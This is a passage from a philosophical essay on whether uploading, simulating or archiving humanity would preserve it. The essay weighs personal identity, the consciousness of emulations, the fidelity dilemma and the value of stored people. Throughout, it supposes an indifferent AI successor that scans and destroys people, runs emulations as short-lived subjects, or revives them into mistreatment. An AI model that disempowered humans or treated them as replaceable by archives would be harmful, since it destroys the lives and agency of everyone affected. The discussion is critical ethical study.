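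The philosopher Derek Parfit, who defended a version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his cases, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. They cannot both be you, because they are two different people. But if only one half had survived the operation, you would have counted that as living through it, and it is hard to see how the survival of the other half could kill you. Parfit concluded that we should care about the mental links themselves, which he called *relation R* and which can connect one person to several later people.

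On the *biological view*, you are an animal and last as long as the animal does. Eric Olson, its best-known defender, holds that you were once a foetus with no mental life at all. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into someone else's head, he thinks you would stay behind with the rest of your body. An emulation has an even weaker claim to be you, because no part of the animal goes into the computer. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says something close to this in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

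*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of uploading by what happens to the brain. *Destructive* uploading slices up a frozen brain and builds a model from the slices. *Nondestructive* uploading scans the brain and leaves it working. In *gradual* uploading, tiny machines each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no neurons remain. Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills people and another that it doesn't, and is unsure which is right.

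The pessimistic argument starts with a nondestructive scan, which leaves two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the same scan destroyed the brain, nothing in the computer would be different. So if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, BioDave's death can hardly turn him into Dave.

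Some philosophers accept that your survival could depend on what happens to someone else. On a *closest-continuer* theory, you survive as whichever later being has the closest relation to you, so a digital copy of Dave is Dave only if the biological Dave is gone. Chalmers notes that many people will dislike this consequence.

Scott Alexander predicted that a curious AI would scan everybody and then destroy the originals as an inconvenience. If it waited a week between the two steps, the scans would lack the last week of each person's life, and on the biological view destroying the originals would simply be killing. Parfit would have disagreed, because he thought that dying while a copy of you carries on is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the copy lacks your last few days.

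The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading. A machine replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, and he stays awake and feels normal throughout. No single month's replacement seems to end his existence, so he should still be there at the end. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some small part, perhaps a single neuron, can kill a person, although we all lose neurons and survive. The process can then go faster, taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives at all these speeds, it is hard to see why he would die if the replacement were instant.

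Chalmers thinks a pessimist should resist the argument at its last step. Perhaps a person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, part brain and part machine, which an instant replacement lacks. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would survive destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate to try it.

This makes the order of events important for a successor. Gradual uploading needs a working brain, and a brain preserved with fixative can never work again. A successor that wanted people to survive on as many theories as possible would have to upload them slowly while they were alive. If it preserved their brains first and left the philosophy for later, it could no longer use gradual uploading, the safest method.

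Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic than Chalmers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited. About 1,000 of them answered a question about whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death", and 27.5% "survival". The rest gave some other answer.

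The same survey found 43.7% in favour of the psychological view of identity and only 19.1% in favour of the biological one, so many philosophers must reject uploading for some reason besides thinking that we are animals. They were much more evenly split than on uploading when asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, with 40.1% answering death and 35.2% survival. The duplicate has a living brain and the emulation doesn't, so some respondents probably doubted that anyone would be conscious in the computer. The comparison is rough, since everyone had to answer about the teletransporter but not about uploading.

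### One scan run twice

A successor could run one scan of a person, Maria, on two computers. On Monday morning both emulations remember lying down for the scan, and both want to phone Maria's husband. By noon one has read the news and the other has argued with a technician, so they are no longer exactly alike. If both were Maria, they would have to be the same person as each other, and they clearly aren't. There is also no reason to pick one over the other.

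On the biological view, neither of the two emulations is Maria. Parfit would say that both preserve everything that matters in her survival, and that asking which one is *really* her is an empty question. The case is harder for a closest-continuer theorist, who holds that a single emulation would be Maria but that neither would be if two were tied. Starting the second computer would therefore end Maria's life, even if it were on another planet and the first emulation never learned of it.

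In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes *token* identity from *type* identity. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. If you burn the manuscript after the book is in print, you lose a token but keep the type. Walker accepts that uploading loses the token, but argues that keeping the type may be worth that loss. In these terms, both emulations are tokens of the Maria type.

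Suppose the successor deletes one of the two emulations. On Parfit's view, deleting it at noon on Monday is not much worse than giving Maria a drug that makes her forget the morning. Deleting it after twenty years ends a life with its own friends and projects, and the other emulation could no more replace it than a twin could. Someone who cares about tokens will say that the deletion kills a person in either case.

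The successor could also make eight billion copies of Maria. The population would then be as large as today's, but at most one of the people alive before would have survived. This would break a promise that everyone would live, but it might not break a promise to keep humanity going, depending on the wording.

### Would anyone be there?

All the optimistic answers assume that the emulation is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. Chalmers writes that if all that remains of him is an upload that cannot be conscious, "then arguably I do not exist at all".

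*Functionalists* think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. *Biological* theorists think that only living things can be conscious. In the 2020 survey, 33% of respondents favoured functionalism about consciousness. On a separate question, 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 26.8% rejected it.

Chalmers's main argument for functionalism uses gradual replacement again. Each silicon part does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so the person behaves exactly as before and keeps saying they are conscious. Three things could happen to their experience.

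If an emulation replaced a brain one neuron at a time, conscious experience could vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron, or a fraction of one, would switch off a whole mind. Experience could instead fade, so that halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely believing that colours looked as vivid as ever. They would be reasoning perfectly well yet badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. The remaining possibility is that experience stays as it was, in which case the finished emulation is conscious.

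In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives several replies, many from other philosophers. Ned Block pointed out that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living material, it would change as that material was replaced, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change.

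Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon parts could do exactly what neurons do. Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signal between neurons that passes straight through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would need to detect it in an impossible number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop harmful chemicals from building up inside them, so their signalling is tied to keeping themselves alive. If the silicon parts behaved differently from neurons, the person would behave differently too, and there would be less reason to expect the same experience.

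A computer could simulate the nitric oxide along with everything else. Seth answers that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. Chalmers agrees, but observes that a simulated computer is still a computer. Both therefore accept that simulation reproduces some things and not others, but they disagree about whether it reproduces consciousness. The replacement argument would settle this if exact replacement parts were possible, but Seth thinks we learn little from imagining parts that may be physically impossible.

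Seth also argues that consciousness grows out of being alive. Living things constantly rebuild their material and regulate their chemistry, and he thinks experience is rooted in the brain's predictions about the body, which help keep it alive. Critics have found this part less convincing. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a philosophical review of the article, Leonard Dung replied that Seth needs a feature that is unique to living things and required for consciousness, and gives no good reason to think any of his candidates is required. Matthias Michel remarked that yeast regulates itself too, and that we digest food and fight infections without being conscious of it. Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a robot could maintain and rebuild itself. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is sympathetic to Seth's approach but thinks most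 of the properties he discusses might not be unique to life.

Two broader doubts concern where to draw the line between life and machinery. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and argues that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who claim that "life is inherently computational". If they are right, consciousness might need life, but a computer might still supply that life.

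These criticisms weaken Seth's case that consciousness requires life, and he accepts that the case may be wrong altogether. They give much less support to the claim that a digital computer is enough for consciousness. That claim still depends on the replacement argument, and therefore on whether exact replacement parts are possible.

Asking the emulations whether they were conscious would not help, because an accurate emulation of someone who believed they were conscious would say yes either way. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced that emulations are conscious once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally. Seth expects machines to give an impression of consciousness that persists, like an optical illusion, even in people who know better. Both predictions could come true whether or not the emulations were conscious.

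If the emulations were not conscious, none of the people would have survived, however good the copies of their memories. The species would not have survived either, since a computer program is not a member of *Homo sapiens*. The emulations might still hold elections, write songs in Portuguese and hear legal appeals. Someone who defined a civilisation purely by such activities could say that ours had continued, but it would be better described as a working model of a civilisation, because nobody in it would be conscious.

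Seth's objection applies to digital computers, not to all artificial systems, and he allows that a machine might be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive. A successor that took him seriously could run its emulations on something much closer to living tissue. But such hardware might need feeding and repair as bodies do, in which case replacing the bodies would save fewer resources.

### What a population would need besides minds

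Even if every emulation is conscious, the emulations don't necessarily form a society. In 1961 a volcano erupted on Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, and its entire population of fewer than 300 people moved to England. They lived near one another, went on marrying and having children, and voted overwhelmingly to go back, which most of them did in 1963. The community clearly survived its time in England. If the authorities had instead kept each islander asleep in a separate hospital, waking them occasionally for an interview, every islander would have survived, but it would be hard to say that the community had.

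Children are the most obvious thing a population of emulations might lack. Copying an adult produces another adult. Producing a child would require emulating a brain that was still growing and wiring itself, and scans of adult brains would be of only limited help with that. But an emulated population that could have children and decided not to, because nobody died, would still seem to be humanity. The ability to have children probably matters more than whether anyone uses it.

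The emulations would also have to be able to add to what they started with. If they could not form new memories, they could recite everything humans had ever thought but could never develop a new fashion or grudge. The same would be true if they could learn but their keeper reset them after every run.

It is less clear whether the emulations would need to make their own decisions. One commenter under *AI Needs Us?* objected that people who survive only in simulations have still lost their power over the future. That is true, but living humans under a successor would have lost it too, and peoples under foreign rule do not stop existing. The emulations would need more modest, local powers, such as being able to choose their friends and work, settle disputes among themselves, and refuse a request.

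Continuity with earlier institutions might depend on how the change happened. If emulations joined existing families and workplaces a few at a time over a century, voting in the same elections and paying off the same mortgages, it would be hard to name a year in which humanity had ended. If the successor instead killed everyone and started the same emulations ten thousand years later in an empty data centre, the earlier institutions would be gone, including the banks and the debts owed to them. The emulations would have to rebuild their institutions from memory. They could probably do it, as refugees sometimes have, and they would be far better placed than children grown from frozen embryos.

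### Ems and laboratory subjects

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of brain emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). They live in dense cities of computers, where a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than we do. They form companies, compete for work, and have their own politics and customs. Because employers can copy the best workers, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. An em can also make a short-lived copy of itself to do a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires.

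Most people alive today would have no copy, and there would be few children, since copying an adult is quicker than raising a child. Even so, the copies would own things, argue about laws and invent new customs. People who think humanity needs human bodies would not count the copies as its next stage, but anyone who defines humanity as a civilisation reasonably could, much as we count our own generation as a continuation of people whose way of life we would find unbearable.

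In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky mention a bleaker possibility, in which an AI occasionally runs human emulations in a controlled setting. If it ran everyone for an hour a year, each person would have had about six weeks of life after a thousand years. If it started every run from the original scan, they would instead have lived through the first hour a thousand times, each time believing that they had just been scanned. The individuals might survive in Parfit's sense, for an hour at a stretch, but nobody could raise a child or finish an argument. The emulations would be much closer to an archive that the AI consults by running it than to a society.

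### The fidelity dilemma

The substitution objection assumes that a successor could have a simulation instead of humanity. The *fidelity dilemma* is a reply to this. A crude simulation will leave out something that living humans supply, so it is not a full substitute. A simulation faithful enough to supply everything they do will contain people, so the successor will have moved humanity into a computer without replacing it.

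The novelist Iain M. Banks described the second half of the dilemma in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in a passage that *AI Needs Us?* quotes at length. The superintelligent Minds in his books sometimes want to predict what a society will do, and for some questions the only method they can find is to model its members individually. Individuals modeled in that much detail hope and suffer like the people they represent, so a Mind that has its answer cannot switch the model off without committing genocide. Banks called this the *simming problem*.

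The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. One of his examples is an AI that creates huge numbers of simulated people to study human psychology and destroys them when it has learned enough.

Neither idea gives an indifferent successor any reason to keep living humans. Banks's Minds face a dilemma about switching off a simulated world because they have a conscience. A successor that wanted only paperclips would switch the simulation off and think no more about it. One that cared about simulated people would presumably care about living people too, with or without the dilemma. The dilemma is about how to describe what the successor has done.

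The dilemma's conclusion is also too strong, because a faithful simulation might contain people without containing humanity. Bostrom's simulated subjects could all be conscious and still have no children, no say in anything and no future. On the biological view of identity, they would not be the people whose brains the AI had scanned, so nobody would have moved into the simulation. To show that humanity had moved, a defender of the dilemma would need a simulation that met conditions like those for a society, and a successor could achieve most of its purposes without building one.

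### A middle level of detail

The dilemma also doesn't hold if a simulation can serve the successor's purpose without being detailed enough to make a person, and for many purposes it clearly can. SimCity's citizens may be good enough for studying traffic, and few would claim that the language models the Stanford researchers built from interviews contained the people interviewed.

Banks's narrator asks how simulated people could react so convincingly without really hoping and suffering. One possible answer comes from language models, which can write convincingly about grief without copying the workings of any brain. Chalmers's replacement argument does not rule out convincing behavior without feeling, since it covers only systems that copy a brain part by part. Seth thinks it is reasonable to build systems that perform useful functions but differ enough from biology to reduce the risk of creating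 consciousness.

*AI Needs Us?* accepts that a coarse model would be enough for routine predictions, but argues that a small, unforeseen invention or a shift in culture could make its predictions wrong. Today's models of people do fail in unfamiliar situations. Centaur, for example, recalled far more digits than any person could. A successor could fix that mistake with a simple cap on memory, which surely would not make it conscious. But to predict behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen, it might have to copy more and more of what produces human behaviour, and nobody knows at what point it would become a person.

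How well the dilemma works therefore depends partly on who is right about consciousness. If functionalism is true and the successor wants human judgement about things it cannot anticipate, a middle level may be hard to find. If Seth is right that computation is not enough for consciousness, even a perfect digital simulation would not be conscious, and the second half of the dilemma fails. But his doubts about silicon neurons support the first half, because they suggest that a digital simulation would always leave something out.

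A successor could run rough models of all eight billion people and switch to full emulations only where the rough models gave conflicting predictions. If a prediction needed full emulations of one person in a thousand for an hour each, and those emulations were conscious, eight million people would wake up, spend an hour reacting to whatever the successor wanted to know about, and stop. Together they would have had about 900 years of experience, roughly what eleven people have in their lifetimes. On Banks's view, the successor would have killed eight million people to get its answer, and there would have been no society for them to belong to at any point in that hour.

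## What is lost in value if humanity is only stored?

Nobody is happy or unhappy in an archive that is never run as a simulation, so any value the archive has must come from what it might lead to or from the worth of what it keeps.

Philosophers disagree about why extinction would be bad. Billions of people will die even if humanity carries on, and the main difference, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, seems to be that other people will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. On *equivalence* views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violent early deaths. On *further-loss* views, it is also bad because of what the world would then lack. *Pro-extinctionists* think having no people would be better. For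 an equivalence theorist, an archive can help only by giving people back the lives the successor took. A further-loss theorist could also value it for the later generations it might make possible.

### Total welfare

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, counting everyone who ever lives. An archive adds nothing to that sum unless people are revived from it, so its value is the chance of revival multiplied by the well-being that those people and their descendants would have, minus any well-being they would displace.

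On this view, a long delay hardly matters. If humanity could last a billion years, spending 10,000 of them in storage would lose one part in 100,000 of the value. Lowering the chance of revival by ten percentage points would lose 10,000 times as much expected value.

The archive's value depends largely on what the successor puts in humanity's place. Suppose a revived humanity would have a total well-being of 100, and revival has a 10% chance. If the successor has filled the Earth with paperclip factories that feel nothing, the archive has an expected value of 10. If it has filled the Earth with digital minds whose total well-being is 300, and reviving humans would mean switching them off, revival would lose 200. A total utilitarian should hope in that case that humanity is never revived. But nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious, so even someone who thinks the machines are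 happy has a reason to keep the archive.

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks how you would react if you knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He doubts that many people would weigh the loss of all future joy against the end of torture and genocide. A total utilitarian can reply that this comparison may be right even if few people would make it.

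### Who could benefit

On *person-affecting* views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Many philosophers also hold that being created can't make a person better off, because if she had never existed, there would have been no one to miss out. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains that death is different because someone who already exists can have a better life as a whole if it continues.

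Suppose Maria is 40 when the successor stores her brain, and would otherwise have lived happily to 85. If nobody revives her, she loses 45 years. A 90% chance of living those years later is worth 40.5 years to her on average, and a 10% chance is worth 4.5. These figures assume that the later years would be as good as the ones she lost and that the person who wakes up is Maria. If she were only half sure that an emulation would be her, the figures would be half as large.

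A child grown from Maria's genome would be a different person. The child might be glad to be alive, but on a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off if the successor never uses her genome file. Frozen embryos are a disputed case because philosophers disagree about whether a person was ever an embryo. A total utilitarian who could save only one archive might choose embryos if they were more likely to lead to a large, happy population, while someone with a person-affecting view would normally choose preserved brains.

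### The chance of revival

Let *r* be the chance each year that somebody revives the people in the archive, and *h* the chance each year that it decays, burns or falls victim to a keeper who needs the space. If both chances are small and stay the same, the probability that revival comes first is

*r* / (*r* + *h*)

If *r* is 0.9% and *h* is 0.1%, neither event happens in most years. One of them happens after about a century on average, and the chance that it is revival is 90%. If *r* is 0.1% and *h* is 0.9%, the average wait is the same, but the chance of revival is only 10%.

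An archive's chance of ever leading to revival depends only on the ratio of its yearly chance of revival to its yearly chance of destruction, so making it very durable may achieve little. If a crystal has a one in a billion chance of being destroyed each year and a one in nine billion chance of leading to revival, its overall chance of leading to revival is 10%.

*r* could easily be this small if the successor had only instrumental motives. Such a successor would revive people only for tasks it couldn't do with fewer resources by reading the archive or using other tools. Its tools would probably improve, so *r* would fall over time. Suppose that nothing can destroy the archive and *r* starts at one in a thousand. If *r* never changed, revival would eventually happen, but if *r* halved every century, the chance of revival over all future time would be only about 13%.

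The successor might also need very few people. Suppose there were a 90% chance that it revived anyone, and that it would then choose 40,000 of the eight billion at random. Each person's chance of revival would be about one in 220,000. A total utilitarian might be content with this, because the 40,000 could have billions of descendants. On a person-affecting view, nearly everybody in the archive would still have lost the rest of their life.

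As *r* falls, *h* is likely to rise, because the keeper has less reason to look after the archive. In the 1970s a cryonics society kept frozen bodies in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth, California. Nine bodies thawed after relatives stopped paying and the society ran out of money.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more people would live happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, as great works of art are. Someone can value humanity in this way without wanting there to be as many people as possible, just as someone can value Gothic cathedrals without wanting to build more of them.

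Much of what seems valuable about humanity is what people do, such as reasoning, making art and trying to treat one another fairly. In that respect humanity is more like a ballet than a painting. Paintings can keep their value in storage, as the National Gallery's did when they were moved from London to a slate quarry in Wales during the Second World War. If dancers stop performing a ballet and only the notation survives, the notation preserves something of the ballet, but not the performances that made it worth keeping.

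Finneron-Burns observes that many people seem to include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it. Such a definition can settle the question about storage without any argument. For example, anyone who defines humanity as a living culture has already decided that storage ends it. She also notes that humanity can seem like a corporate entity, separate from its members. A company with no staff or business can stay on the official register for years, but its former customers would have little reason to care whether it does.

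Frick describes generations that each start from nothing. This case suggests that a humanity rebuilt from embryos would also need to inherit the culture of the old one.

One objection to Frick is that his reason to preserve humanity is too easy to satisfy. A successor could satisfy it by keeping 40,000 people and killing everyone else. Frick can reply that humanity has final value in addition to each person's claim not to be killed, so the killing would still be a terrible wrong. This seems right, but it means that most of the case against archiving eight billion people must rest on what archiving does to each of them.

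### Why the living need successors

Scheffler imagines that an asteroid will wipe out humanity soon after your death. He is mainly interested in how knowing this would affect your life. Although you would still die at the usual age, he thinks many of your projects would seem less worth pursuing. Cancer researchers, for example, often work towards cures they may not live to see, but they would have less reason to do so if no patients would be left to benefit.

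Some of this reaction would be grief for friends who were going to die young. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over twenty-five years. Everyone can live a normal lifespan, but he finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread and perhaps even spoil people's enjoyment of books and food. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

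Suppose a successor will put everyone into storage thirty days after a cancer researcher dies. If it is certain to revive them a century later, her cure will arrive late but still help people. If the chance of revival is 10%, her work has lost most of its point. If there is no chance, her work has no more point than it would if an asteroid were going to kill everyone that day instead.

A false promise of revival would not solve the problem. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will continue. He thinks we would not expect the drug to make our activities valuable again, because we think their value depends on humanity actually continuing. He allows that we could be wrong, at least for some activities. If we are right, a successor that stored everyone without warning would make some of their past work less valuable, even though nobody had time to despair.

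The kind of revival matters too. According to Scheffler, people want a future society in which they would still feel at home, so that dying is more like leaving a party early. People revived from preserved brains might remember you, but children raised from embryos would be human strangers. Scheffler thinks a new species of nonhuman persons might offer "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. A successor that kept up human traditions might offer such consolation, but he doubts we would find it as good as human survival.

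The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, objected that Scheffler's view turns the value of our lives into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Each generation seems to need an endless stream of later ones to "pay in", according to an article from the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. But humanity will end one day. If the last generation's lives have no value because no one follows them, the value of the previous generation's lives seems threatened too, and so on back to ours.

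Scheffler allows exceptions to his view. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter just as much to people with no successors, and that friendship would probably remain important. A cancer cure would therefore be worth finding even if only the last generation used it. If so, a revived humanity would not have to last forever to make earlier work worthwhile.

Toby Handfield also argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from particular people's attachments and projects, in his view those of the last few generations. Everyone in an archive would belong to the last generation until somebody revived them. Unlike a genome, a preserved brain might still hold a person's plans for a half-written book, and those plans would be a reason to revive that person.

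### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. In one of his examples, somebody destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this person has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The argument that scans, archives or simulations could replace living humans similarly treats humans as containers for information or judgement. Cohen's argument gives an AI that cares only about making paperclips no reason to spare anyone, but it explains why someone who cared about humanity could regret losing it even if the minds that replaced it were happier and wiser.

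Storage would satisfy Cohen if it kept the same people, much as moving a statue to a warehouse keeps the same statue. Building new people from genome files would be more like destroying the statue and casting another from its mould.

In his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Ralf Bader objects that the replacement, once made, will also be an existing valuable thing. Suppose that humanity is worth 100, and that Cohen's bias adds 20 to the value of whatever exists. A society of digital minds worth 110 should not replace humanity, because 110 is less than 120. But if the exchange happens anyway, the digital society is then worth 130. Someone who opposed the exchange would now have to oppose reversing it, even if the people in the archive counted as existing and were still worth 120.

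Nebel makes a similar objection with the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. If we had only a valuable medieval fake, Cohen's principle would give us reason to preserve the fake but none to recover the original. Nebel instead bases the reason for preserving something on what is good for that thing. Just as a friendship can go better if it continues, humanity could go better if somebody revived it, and that would be a reason to open the archive. The digital society might by then have its own claim to continue, but humans need so little of the resources a successor could reach that there would probably be room for both.

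Nebel also discusses a version of conservatism, which he attributes to Scheffler, that says we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. He objects that a great work of art would be worth saving even if nobody appreciated it. An archive of humanity kept by an indifferent successor would also have nobody to appreciate it, since everyone who valued humanity would be stored inside. Nebel's own account still gives a reason to preserve the archive, because what is good for humanity does not depend on whether anyone awake cares.

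### Revival into something worse

On Nebel's account, revival has to be good for whoever or whatever comes back, and it might not be. Soares and Yudkowsky, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, expect mostly unhappy endings if an AI occasionally runs stored people or sells them to aliens. A successor with a use for revived people would treat them only as well as that use required, and this might last far longer than a human lifetime.

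Suppose the archive has a 90% chance of revival, and that one revival in ten is bad. The chance of a good revival is then 81% and the chance of a bad one is 9%. If a good revival is worth 1 and a bad one is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the average value is

0.81 × 1 − 0.09 × 10 = −0.09

The archive would be worse than nothing, even though a good revival would be nine times as likely as a bad one. If that ratio stayed the same, making revival more likely would make the archive even worse.

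Stored genomes have the least value on some person-affecting views. Many people who hold such views think it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. By that reasoning, a genome archive could do harm but no good, so it would be better to delete it. Preserved brains might still be worth the risk, because keeping them could benefit people who have already lived.

The main argument for keeping an archive despite the danger is its option value, since it may be the only way to bring humanity back. But whoever holds the archive controls that option. If the holder is a successor with no concern for the people inside, learning more might only help it find a profitable way to mistreat them. Keeping the archive makes more sense if it might pass to somebody kinder, or if the successor might come to care about human welfare.

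People might also disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. One person might accept a 9% chance of something terrible for an 81% chance of more life, while another would rather stay dead. A successor that cared about their answers would have to ask people before storing them. Most of the several hundred people whom cryonics organisations have preserved chose it themselves, without knowing who might revive them or why.
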